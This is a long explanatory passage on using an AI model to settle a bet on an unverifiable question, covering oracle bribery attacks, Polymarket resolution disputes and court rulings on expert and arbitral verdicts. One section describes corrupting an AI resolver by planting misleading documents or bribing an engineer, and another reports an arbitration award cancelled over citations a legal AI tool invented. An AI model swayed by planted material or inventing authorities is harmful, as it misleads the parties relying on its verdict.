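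Each voter in such a system earns money for predicting the other voters' answers, not for being right. This hardly matters if the question is the temperature in San Francisco, because everyone can read a thermometer and expects everyone else to do the same, so the true temperature is the best guess at what others will say.

Without something like a thermometer to consult, voters have no shared measurement to guide their votes. Suppose a philosopher is 70 percent confident that moral realism is true but thinks there is an 80 percent chance that most voters will say it is false. If the reward for matching the majority is $10, voting for her own view pays $2 on average and voting against it pays $8. The other voters may be reasoning the same way. They could all settle on whichever answer seems most conventional, perhaps the result of a famous survey, even if most of them privately doubt it.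 People would notice a bad vote on the temperature and stop using the system, but nothing comparable would happen after a bad vote on moral realism.

### What it costs to buy a verdict

A token vote is safe from a profit-seeking attacker only if the cost of corruption (what the attacker must spend to get a false verdict) exceeds the profit from that verdict. UMA's designers intend that buying enough tokens to control a vote will always cost more than anyone could gain from it. But the value of the tokens and the size of the bets can change independently.

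Suppose an oracle's voting tokens are worth $100 million in total and a simple majority decides. If every holder votes, an attacker needs to buy about $50 million of them. He still owns the tokens afterwards, so he loses only as much as their price falls once people learn that the oracle gave a false answer. If holders of only a fifth of the tokens vote, he can outvote them by buying about $20 million of tokens from holders who don't vote.

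| Turnout and later token price | Attacker's loss on tokens | Net result if the false verdict wins $10m | Net result if it wins $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote, price falls to zero | $50m | −$40m | +$150m |
| All vote, price halves | $25m | −$15m | +$175m |
| A fifth vote, price halves | $10m | $0 | +$190m |
| All vote, price doesn't fall | $0 | +$10m | +$200m |

These figures exclude the rise in price as the attacker buys tokens, which would make the attack more expensive, and any bet the attacker places on the token's later fall, which would make it cheaper. Either way, a vote that is safe for $10 million of bets can be unsafe for $200 million. One disputed Polymarket question drew more than $200 million in trading, though trading volume overstates what an attacker could win because the same contract can change hands many times. An attacker could also manipulate several outcomes in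 one round of voting, so the tokens must be worth enough to secure all the open bets combined.

The last row of the table is the worrying one for Ava and Ben. The attacker loses money only if people discover the verdict was false. If he buys a verdict on moral realism and nobody can show it is wrong, the tokens may keep their price, and he can resell them.

Raising the value of the tokens is expensive too. Suppose $200 million of bets are open at any time, and the designers want a majority of the tokens to be worth that much, so the whole supply must be worth $400 million. Investors who want a 10 percent annual return will pay that price only if fees bring in about $40 million a year, unless they expect the price to rise. If each bet lasts a month, $2.4 billion of bets are placed each year and a fee of 1.7 percent is enough, but if each bet lasts a year, the fee has to be 20 percent. The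 parties to a deal that took 20 years to settle would have to pay that fee every year, which would soon use up the stake.

### A bribe that costs nothing

An attacker may not need to buy tokens. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a cheaper method, which Buterin credits to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is any small extra amount.

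Suppose the true answer is no, P is $10 and epsilon is $1. The attacker wants a yes, and he promises to pay $11 to everyone who votes yes, but only if the majority votes no. One voter's payoffs are as follows.

| | Vote no | Vote yes, no bribe on offer | Vote yes, bribe on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote no | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most others vote yes | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Without the bribe, the voter does best by matching the others. With it, she does better by voting yes whatever the others do, because she gets $11 instead of $10 in the top row and $10 instead of nothing in the bottom row. She doesn't have to expect the attack to succeed, since the attacker has promised to cover her loss if it fails. If everyone reasons this way, everyone votes yes, and the attacker owes nothing because the attack succeeded.

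The attacker needs enough money to make the promise credible. With 1,000 equal voters, the most he could owe is $11 to each of 499 people, or $5,489. If the voters who lose a nearly even vote also forfeit a $1,000 deposit, he has to promise $1,011 each and show that he has about $504,000. He still gets all of it back if the attack works.

Buterin considers other repairs and finds weaknesses in each. A later vote could decide who deserved a reward in the earlier one, so that the attacker has to corrupt every future round as well. But if voters expect the attacker to win some distant round, they have a reason to side with him in the round before it, and so on back to the present. Appealing to more voters of the same kind is therefore weak protection. Voters could also agree that 51 percent will vote for the truth and 49 percent for the attacker's answer, so that the 49 percent collect the bribe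 while the true answer still wins. But each voter in the majority would earn more by switching sides, so the agreement would fail.

An attacker can also put the promise into a smart contract, so that voters don't have to trust him. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents working contracts that bribe validators, the people who help run Ethereum. One pays for votes on which version of the ledger counts. A similar contract could probably pay oracle voters. Sealed ballots would not prevent this if voters later reveal them on the ledger, where the contract can check them.

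Spreading votes among many small token holders can make the votes cheaper to buy, even though a corrupt verdict could destroy the value of the holders' tokens. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) makes this argument about miners, who add new entries to some blockchains, but the reasoning also fits voters. Suppose a voter holds $100,000 of tokens that would become worthless after an attack. If her vote changes the attack's chance of success by only one in a thousand, voting for it costs her $100 in expectation. A bribe slightly above $100 is enough, because the other holders bear nearly all of the harm from her vote.

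The P + epsilon argument assumes that most voters care only about money and believe the promise. Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, and Buterin accepts that voting schemes may also work in practice. Some people will vote honestly even when it costs them $1, but it would be less sensible to count on that when it costs them $1 million.

### Splitting the system as a last resort

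Buterin's own remedy lets the people who use the oracle overrule its voters. After a vote, the deposits stay frozen for an hour. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can raise an alarm by putting down a large deposit, say 50 times P. The system then splits into two copies, called forks, each with its own currency. One treats A as the answer and the other treats B. In each fork, voters who gave that fork's answer receive five times P and the others lose ten times P.

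Users then choose which fork to use for future questions. If one fork gives the temperature in San Francisco as four billion degrees, people will abandon it, and its currency, most of which the attackers will hold, will lose its value. Programs that can't check the answer can follow the fork whose currency is worth more. Augur forks in this way only when repeated rounds of increasingly large bonds have failed to settle a dispute. Its token holders must then move their tokens permanently to one version of the outcome. A fork disrupts the whole market, so the designers hope that the threat of one will be enough to keep reporters honest.

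A fork would do little for Ava and Ben. Forking works because users can see which answer is true, but on the question of moral realism each fork might keep its own believers, with Ben and Ava each recognising the one where they had won. Their stakes are a further problem. Buterin notes that a system can copy itself only if it doesn't control anything of value outside itself. The $50 million in escrow can't be duplicated the way a blockchain's own token can, so somebody would still have to decide which fork the bank should obey.

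### What carries over to an AI resolver

The cost-of-corruption condition applies to any resolver, but it may be harder to meet when many agreements name the same AI model. Suppose 500 pairs each stake $1 million on one model's answer to one question. A single false verdict could redirect $500 million, and everyone who stood to gain would have a reason to help pay for it. Yet bribing an engineer or planting a misleading document wouldn't necessarily cost more than it would for a single agreement. Ava and Ben therefore need to know how much other money depends on their model, and they might ask for a limit on that amount.

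Adding more models to a panel helps only if an attacker has to corrupt each one separately. Five copies of one model would probably all be misled by the same planted argument, so corrupting five would take little more effort than corrupting one. Developers should also avoid rewarding the models for agreeing with each other. On questions whose answers can't be checked, a model trained that way would do best by guessing what the others will say, like the philosopher in the token vote.

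Some of these weaknesses come from token voting and don't apply to AI models. Nobody can take control of a model's verdict by buying a majority of voting tokens. A P + epsilon promise gives a model no reason to change its answer if the model receives nothing for matching a majority, though it might still tempt the people who run the model. A model can also give its reasons, while a price feed supplies only a number. However, a model has no deposit to lose. Its developer could post one, but the parties could claim it after a false verdict only if the answer could be checked.

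Ava and Ben also have more time than a lending platform. The bZx attack was over in one transaction, and Mango's oracle price rose thirteenfold in half an hour. Even in DeFi, *SoK* found that 56 percent of attacks took more than one transaction, leaving defenders some time to step in. If Ava and Ben include a voiding clause, they will already be delaying payment after the verdict, and others could use that time to look for tampering. A one-day delay would have protected Mango, because by then MNGO was trading below 3 cents. On moral realism, a delay could expose a forged message or a bribed engineer, but no market price would later show that the answer itself was wrong.

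## Why do prediction markets dispute their outcomes?

In many disputes over prediction market outcomes, traders disagree about what the question meant, and no one is attacking the market. The traders have all seen the same evidence, such as a photograph or a company filing, so a more knowledgeable resolver would be little help.

Disputes over outcomes are rare. Polymarket said that only 0.21 percent of its markets went to a vote of UMA token holders over twelve months (Devor 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues 2026) classified 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54 percent ended in a ruling of "too early", which means that someone had proposed an answer prematurely. The rest ended in Yes (25 percent), No (19 percent) or "unknown" (2 percent).

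Most markets resolve without a dispute, but the disputed ones tend to be large. According to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, which cites Bloomberg, UMA voters settled 230 Polymarket contracts in April 2026, and those contracts had drawn more than $1 billion in trading. ReadOn's *Strange Judges* (2026) puts all trading on Polymarket in the first quarter at $26.2 billion, or about $8.7 billion a month. The disputed share by value was therefore probably closer to 10 percent than to 0.21 percent, although some of the $1 billion must have been traded before April.

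### Words that traders read differently

In 2025 Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He usually wore military-style clothes, but in late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers. Some news outlets called it a suit and others didn't. UMA voters ruled No on the market, which The Defiant (2026) puts at $237 million. Traders who had bet on Yes were furious, since they could point to a photograph and to journalists who had called the outfit a suit.

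The drafters could have avoided this by defining a suit, for example as a jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth, or by naming one news agency and accepting whatever word it used. They did neither, so traders had to guess how the voters would interpret "suit". One trader, who goes by RememberAmalek, admitted to betting on UMA's rulings and not on the underlying facts, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*.

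Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket's US platform would go "live" before the end of the year. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders couldn't agree on whether that counted as going live.

#### A "permanent" peace

A demanding adjective such as "permanent" can cause as much disagreement as a vague noun. In 2026 Polymarket offered contracts with different deadlines on a permanent peace agreement between Iran and the United States. According to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, the rules required an agreement that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease" and excluded temporary ceasefires. In mid-June the two governments announced a memorandum that declared an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations but gave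 them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. By then the contracts had drawn more than $345 million in trading.

Both readings are reasonable. The memorandum contained the required word, but it left Iran's nuclear programme to a 60-day negotiation, which made the arrangement look temporary. The contract with a June 15 deadline also required a signed agreement, or announcements from both governments that they had signed one, and the official signing came on June 17, according to Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling*. UMA voters still ruled Yes. When Ynetnews reported the ruling, the two countries were attacking each other and a group of losing traders was threatening to sue.

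Trading continued throughout the dispute. The June 15 contract had drawn $66 million when The Next Web described the dispute, and The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) put the total above $120 million on June 17. Ynetnews later reported $177 million. So well over half of the trading took place after the dispute had begun, when a trader could profit by predicting how the voters would vote, without knowing anything new about Iran.

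### Evidence that arrives late, conflicts or changes

Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31, 2026, but disclosed the sale only after May 31. One Polymarket contract would pay out if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by that date. UMA voters ruled No, with 98.6 percent of the voting power in the final review, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. The Defiant puts the dispute at $85 million.

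According to Galaxy (2026), traders who bet Yes pointed out that the rules named Strategy's own information as the main source, and that the company's filing dated the sale within the period. Those who bet No replied that there was no public confirmation of a sale at the deadline, so the market could not be resolved on one. Their concern was practical, since a company might reveal a sale years later and a market can't stay open indefinitely. But the rules set a deadline only for the sale, not for its announcement, so the Yes reading fits the text better. A separate, later deadline for the evidence would have prevented the dispute. Two traders sued Polymarket in a New York court on July 3, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices (The Block, *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*, 2026).

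In other cases the evidence arrives on time but the authorities disagree. Polymarket's market on Venezuela's July 2024 presidential election drew about $6 million. Its rules named official information from Venezuela as the primary source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting, and they included no way to choose between the two if they conflicted. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner. The opposition published tally sheets from polling stations that showed a clear victory for Edmundo González, and many foreign governments and news organisations doubted the official result. UMA voters ruled for González. He probably did win the vote, but people who had bet on Maduro had reason to complain, because the market's primary source had named Maduro the winner.

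Relying on a single authority avoids that conflict, but it means a cheat has only one source to alter. In November 2025, Polymarket users traded over $1 million on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. The market relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Shortly before the market resolved, somebody edited the map to show Russian forces holding a key junction in the town. The market paid out on Yes, and the edit was gone by the next morning. The institute said it had not authorised the change. The rules could have required the map to show the same result for several days in a row. Polymarket does something similar for its short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices, which settle on an average over a period.

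### Rules that miss the point of the question

After American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28, 2026, people who had bet that he would leave power expected to be paid. Traders had spent $54 million on Kalshi's market "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", according to 404 Media's *Kalshi and Polymarket Bet That the Depravity Economy Has No Bottom*. But the market's rules had an exception for death, so Kalshi settled the contracts at the last price before he died instead of paying Yes holders in full.

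Kalshi made the exception because regulated American prediction markets are not supposed to offer bets on death, as Next Event Horizon's *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* explains. The ruling followed the written rules but went against what most people would understand by the question in the market's title, since a supreme leader who dies is out of office.

Polymarket's international site had no such exception, but traders there still disputed the outcome. They had wagered more than $115 million on whether Khamenei would be out by February 28. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that the company had paid neither side by March 3, while traders argued over the timing of the attack.

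Drafters can also leave out a possible outcome. The 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess ended with two winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's system allowed only one outcome to be true, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes.

### Who decides

Polymarket sends disputes to UMA partly for legal reasons. It settled with the CFTC in 2022 over alleged breaches of American trading rules, and letting outside token holders decide disputes strengthened its argument that it was an offshore platform beyond the agency's reach. Bloomberg found that nine anonymous wallets cast roughly half of these holders' votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money.

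In the Iran vote, 565 people took part, and seven wallets held 50.3 percent of the votes. All seven voted Yes. These figures come from Omer Aganihu, a trader who lost about $2,300 on the market and gave his analysis to an Israeli newspaper. By his count, the seven wallets had enough votes to decide the outcome alone, but The Block reported that 99 percent of the voting power backed Yes, so nearly all the other votes were also for Yes.

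But that agreement is weak evidence that Yes was right. Voters argue in a public chatroom before they decide, so small holders can see which way the large ones lean and protect their tokens by following them. *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) warns that people may be afraid to vote for the truth once a large holder has visibly backed a false answer. In March 2025, UMA voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States when no such deal existed. Traders had exchanged about $7 million on the market, and Polymarket blamed a large token holder for the result.

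Buying enough tokens to win a vote is no longer very expensive. In May 2026 the entire supply of UMA tokens was worth about $46 million, and their price had fallen 98 percent from its 2021 peak. Liu and colleagues compared the money at risk in about 3,000 disputed markets with the value of the tokens voters had committed at the time. In 24 of those markets, an attacker could have gained more from a false ruling than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

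#### Voters with bets

UMA has no effective way to stop people from voting on markets where they hold bets. Devor's team at Barron's randomly sampled 50 disputed markets and found voters with active bets in 36 of them, and in every case the vote matched the bet. The Wall Street Journal found a voter with a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five, as Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. The two newspapers studied different periods and may have linked wallets to accounts in different ways.

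Someone who honestly thinks the answer is Yes will bet on Yes and vote for it, so a vote that matches a bet doesn't prove that the bet caused it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes of people with bets had not changed any outcome, and Polymarket argues that the penalty for losing a vote discourages dishonesty. But voters who back a false ruling pay no penalty if it wins. Voters can also buy more of a contract while the vote is open. On one market in March 2026, the price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents after a holder of about 10 percent of the votes announced support for Yes in the chatroom.

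UMA.rocks, a group that votes on behalf of many token holders, dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations of manipulation. He denied the allegations but admitted that he regularly bet on the disputes he judged. He defended the practice by saying that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest", who would spend five minutes at most on research.

Scout is right that somebody has to pay for careful reading, but voters can be paid directly for checking the evidence instead of through a bet. Liu and colleagues simulated such a scheme. If checking costs the average voter $1, or about five minutes of work, a total reward of about $120 would attract enough voters for 99 percent of the markets they considered feasible. If it costs $4, the total rises to about $480. The losing side of a dispute typically forfeits a $750 bond, which would cover either sum. Under their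 design, anyone who posts a bond can also appeal a ruling to a trusted reviewer, who can take the tokens of people who voted for a false answer.

#### Kalshi's review and Polymarket's clarifications

Kalshi decides disputes over all of its markets itself, and its decisions are final. An unhappy trader knows that Kalshi made the decision and that the CFTC, with which it is registered, oversees the company. There is also no vote on outcomes in which someone could buy a majority. A spokesperson told Barron's that Kalshi avoids disputes by writing contracts that cover "all possible event scenarios", but its question about the top-ranked AI model didn't name a leaderboard.

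A company that settles its own markets also judges its own drafting mistakes. When Kalshi ruled on its Khamenei market, it was interpreting an exception it had written, and it had to protect its reputation and its standing with its regulator. Polymarket would have had an even clearer conflict of interest if it had ruled alone on whether its own US platform was live. An outside resolver is useful in such cases if it has no stake in the outcome, but UMA's voters often do.

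In practice, Polymarket has a good deal of influence over UMA's voters. In March 2026, traders had bet $12 million on whether President Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, that month. Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the war with Iran, but Chinese state media never confirmed a March conversation. At the end of the month, Polymarket announced that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken. Dozens of UMA voters then switched sides, and the market resolved No. Polymarket's rules let it clarify a question after trading begins as long as it doesn't change the question's basic intent, but a clarification like this one nearly decides the outcome. On another occasion, the company disagreed with UMA's ruling and refunded traders.

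#### Safeguards as of December 2026

By May 2026, traders had disputed more than 1,150 Polymarket markets that year, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" in March and promised improvements. The safeguards in place as of December mostly apply to the first stage, before any vote. UMA lets only approved addresses propose an answer (although Polymarket still tells users that anyone can). An automated system run by Risk Labs, the foundation behind UMA, flags doubtful proposals, and people then get longer to object. A routine sports result can become final after 15 minutes, while a question about a war may stay open well past the usual two hours.

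These measures should reduce premature proposals, which caused more than half of past votes. They don't address concentrated voting power or voters who have bet on the outcome, and token holders still decide the hard cases. Polymarket's newer US platform doesn't use UMA, but most Polymarket trading takes place on the international site, which does.

Even honest voters who hold no bets couldn't have found a correct answer to some of these questions. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets from their security guarantee, because a system can't sensibly punish people for a wrong answer when no single answer is right. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tests AI resolvers on disputed Polymarket questions. Such a resolver would have no bets to protect, but it would have to work with the same ambiguous wording.

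### Fixing what "moral realism" means

Traders disagreed over one photograph even though they all knew what a suit was. Ava and Ben are betting on a term that philosophers have defined in many ways. They can't expect a future AI to discover which meaning they had in mind, so they need to choose one before they sign. The most useful way to choose is probably to list the conclusions a model might reach and decide who would be paid for each. The table below shows this for two wordings that sound alike.

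| What the model concludes | "Some moral claims are true" | "Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts exist independently of all minds | Yes | Yes |
| Moral truths are the rules that fully rational people would agree on | Yes | Disputed |
| Moral truths depend on what each culture believes | Yes | No |
| Moral claims try to state facts, but there are no such facts | No | No |
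| Moral claims express feelings and can't be true or false | No | No |

The second row would cause a quarrel much like the one over "permanent". No real person's opinion makes the rules true, so Ava could say that they hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Ben could reply that the rules depend on what imagined rational people would think.

The choice also changes the price. Suppose Ava and Ben both give the first row a 10 percent chance and the second row 15 percent, and Ben stakes 50 units as before. If only the first row pays Ava, the fair payment to Ben in all other cases is 5.6 units. If the second row pays her too, her chance of winning is 25 percent and the fair payment is 16.7 units. A dispute over the word "anyone" could therefore triple the price. Ava should settle it by asking which conclusions would make resources matter more to her. If she would care just as much about rules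 that rational people would agree on, the second row should pay her. If she wouldn't, including that row would mean paying Ben more when she loses for a chance to win units she has no special use for.

Some conclusions won't fit any row. A model might conclude that there are facts about suffering but none about justice. Ava and Ben would then be in the same position as the chess bettors with two winners, unless they had agreed to split or return the stake. They also need to rank their authorities. If their agreement named an AI model but also mentioned a consensus of philosophers, they would have copied the Venezuelan rule, and whoever lost under one authority would appeal to the other. They should also decide who, if anyone, can clarify the question after signing.

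They can test the wording today at almost no cost by writing out twenty imaginary verdicts, some deliberately awkward, and asking several people and several current AI models who would be paid under each one. Wherever the answers differ, the wording needs more work, which they can do without knowing whether moral realism is true.

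## Will an expert's or an AI's verdict bind the parties?

Suppose Ava and Ben have agreed on the wording, the model's answer favors Ava, and Ben refuses to pay. If a third party holds his stake, he may sue to get it back; otherwise Ava will have to sue him. In either case, the judge will ask what Ben promised to accept, not whether moral realism is true. What he promised depends a good deal on whether the contract treats the model as an arbitrator, an expert or neither.

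### Arbitrators and experts

An arbitrator is a private judge who hears both sides, applies the law to the facts and decides who owes what, usually with written reasons. The decision is called an award. Under a treaty called the New York Convention, the winner can ask courts in more than 170 countries to enforce the award against the loser's property.

Expert determination is narrower. The contract names someone with special knowledge, often an accountant, to answer one stated question, such as what a company's shares are worth. The expert needn't hold a hearing, and needn't give reasons unless the contract requires them. The finding binds the parties only because they promised to accept it, so if the loser won't pay, the winner has to sue for breach of contract.

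English courts rarely disturb an expert's finding, and *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001) is a leading case on when they will. The buyer and seller of a cargo of gasoil agreed that an independent inspector would test it and that his finding would be final unless there was fraud or manifest error. The contract specified a laboratory method for measuring density, but the inspector used a newer, more accurate one. The Court of Appeal held that his finding did not bind the buyer, because he hadn't followed the parties' instructions, and it made no difference that his method was better. The court also read "manifest error" narrowly, as a blunder so obvious that nobody could reasonably disagree about it.

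Ava and Ben could easily repeat the inspector's mistake. If their contract names one version of a model and someone asks a newer version because it reasons better, the loser can probably have the verdict set aside. If the right model answered the right prompt, the loser could still claim manifest error. That claim would almost never succeed on moral realism, because competent philosophers disagree about it, but it might succeed on a growth figure if the model had misplaced a decimal point. The manifest error exception therefore protects the parties best on questions where they could have caught the mistake themselves. Fraud would release Ben on any question, but he would have to prove, say, that Ava had paid an engineer to alter the answer.

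Delaware law governs many American company sales, and the state's Court of Chancery distinguished experts from arbitrators in *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018). The buyer and seller of a business disagreed over payments that depended on tax savings. Their contract sent such disputes to an accounting firm acting as an expert and not as an arbitrator, and the court followed that wording. It reasoned that an expert settles a factual question within its field, and that parties who appoint one don't normally give it authority over questions of law.

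A contract's meaning is usually a question of law. If Ava and Ben appoint a model as their expert under Delaware law, the model might decide which moral facts exist, while a judge decides whether the phrase "whatever anyone thinks" covers imaginary rational people. They can avoid this split by having the contract say that the model also interprets the question. The table of conclusions they used to fix the wording would also help, since it leaves a judge little to interpret.

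Arbitrators have more freedom to interpret a contract, but American courts sometimes decide that they have rewritten it. The businessman Mike Lindell offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that data he had released did not come from the 2020 US election. The contest's judges rejected an entry from Robert Zeidman, a software developer, but he won in arbitration. In 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the award because it thought the arbitrators had added a requirement that the contest rules didn't contain. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify ‘Manifest Disregard’* (2026). That left open whether American courts may also cancel an award for "manifest disregard" of the law. A lawyer quoted by Law360 (2026) describes this as a fail-safe against an arbitrator who knows a clear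 rule and deliberately ignores it.

### Two contested questions given to people

People have already bet large sums on how human judges would answer a disputed question. Rootclaim, an Israeli company that uses probability calculations to analyse controversies, offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusion that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Peter Miller took the bet and argued that the virus had passed to people from animals. The two sides agreed on two judges with scientific training, Will Van Treuren and Eric Stansifer. Miller debated Rootclaim's founder, Saar Wilf, on video for about 15 hours over three sessions. The judges also read written material and asked questions, and in early 2024 both decided for Miller.

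Rootclaim paid after losing but still disagreed with the result. It argued that the judges had handled the probabilities badly, and that a live debate favours whoever has more details at hand. Ava and Ben could reasonably hope for the same outcome, since a contract only requires the loser to pay, even if he disagrees with the verdict. But Rootclaim had reasons to pay that Ben may lack. It had publicly challenged people to take its money, and because it sells its judgement, refusing would have badly damaged its reputation.

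OpenAI and Microsoft made a much larger deal depend on a much vaguer question, whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Under their partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once it had. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that is hard to apply in a contract. According to press reports from December 2024, a 2023 agreement between the companies instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. An accountant could at least try to estimate those profits, but they have little to do with what most people mean by general intelligence.

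In October 2025 the companies agreed that once OpenAI declared AGI, "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel" (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would have to share revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service, until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first. The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply.

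The panel never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies said in a statement published by Microsoft that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, and Willison reads the new wording the same way.

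OpenAI and Microsoft could drop the question because neither needed the answer. They wanted to know how long the payments would last, and a date and a cap settle that with much less risk of a lawsuit. Ava and Ben can't do the same, because Ava wants the money only if moral realism is true. Many other parties who think they need an AI resolver may find, as the two companies apparently did, that a date or a sum of money would serve them better.

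### An AI that drafts and a person who signs

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the largest organisations that administer arbitrations, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles two-party construction disputes that are below a set value and can be decided on documents alone. Both sides have to opt in. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct the summary, then analyses the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it. By March 2026, the system had not issued any awards.

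Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* treats these safeguards as a useful model. They suit the AAA's cases well. For example, a builder and a customer disputing an unpaid invoice can both tell whether the summary is right, and the arbitrator can compare the draft with the invoice and the contract.

A human arbitrator's signature would help Ava and Ben less. She could check that the model's sources exist and that its argument doesn't contradict itself, but she couldn't confirm that moral realism is true. If she may change the answer whenever she disagrees, the deal depends on her own philosophical views, and Ava and Ben could have just asked her. If she may not, she is only certifying that the model ran properly. That is useful, but the contract should describe her role that way, so that neither side later argues that she should have worked through the question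 herself.

### The award with invented cases

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court cancelled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist. The judgment, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), is apparently the first of its kind anywhere.

Centre de Santé Osman, a private care home for adults, signed agreements with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but its first resident didn't arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about C$1.2 million for the time its beds had stood ready. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The governing agreement allowed 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, didn't send one until August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from an agreed list of ten. After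 a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the arbitrator had got the law wrong, because Quebec doesn't let contracts shorten the three-year legal time limit for suing. That argument failed because a Quebec court can't cancel an award for a legal error, even a serious one, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. The judge, Martin Sheehan, added that Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar contract term requiring a builder to give notice of a claim within 120 days.

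Their other argument was about the authorities Jeanniot had cited. These were a scholarly article that nobody could find, three court decisions whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases, and an arbitration award that Quebec's legal information service confirmed did not exist. He had cited the award to show that arbitrators accept 30-day limits set by contract, but the nearest real decision concerned a 30-day limit set by statute. He used no other authorities to support his own reasoning, and the rest of his citations came from his summary of the parties' arguments.

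The health authority replied that no expert had shown that Jeanniot used AI. The judge didn't think he needed an expert. He found, on the balance of probabilities, that Jeanniot had delegated part of his authority and failed to review the result. He cancelled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

Jeanniot gives a different account. Mayer Brown reports that he told *Global Arbitration Review* he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, he made the decision and the tool only added citations, so "delegated" is a harsh word for what happened. But the judge's other reason, that writing out the reasons for a decision often shows a judge that a first impression was wrong, holds up even on Jeanniot's account. If Jeanniot had looked up the cases and found nothing, he might have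 reconsidered.

Jeanniot's answer may well have been defensible, but a court set aside his award because of how he supported it. If he had honestly misread three real cases and reached a worse answer, the award would have stood. Courts review arbitration this way deliberately, because the parties agreed to accept an arbitrator's mistakes but not a different procedure. A court will therefore protect the process Ava and Ben wrote down but do almost nothing about a wrong answer.

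#### If the parties had chosen the AI

Sheehan compared the procedure the parties had agreed on with the one the arbitrator followed. Osman and the health authority had agreed that a man on their list would decide. Ava and Ben would have agreed that a model will decide, so their contract requires letting it decide, and a human who overruled it would depart from the agreed procedure. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the case, likewise concludes that parties who have asked for an AI's decision would have very little room to get the award cancelled.

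That is probably right about the test the court applied, but some of Sheehan's concerns remain even when the parties consent. He warned that the public may lose confidence in justice if a machine seems to have decided a case, and that AI is generally unable to weigh human values. He wrote that computer programs follow "a programmed logic designed to produce a predetermined result". That description fits a tax calculator better than a model that can produce arguments for several sides of a moral question, but a judge who believes it may be reluctant to enforce a model's verdict on ethics. Some laws also limit what the parties can agree to. In France, only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown.

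Other courts may follow Sheehan's reasoning, though they don't have to. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that the Quebec rule he applied closely matches one in the New York Convention and another in the United Nations model law on arbitration, which many countries have adopted. Judges applying those rules generally look for a serious defect or one that affected the result. Sheehan said an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor point.

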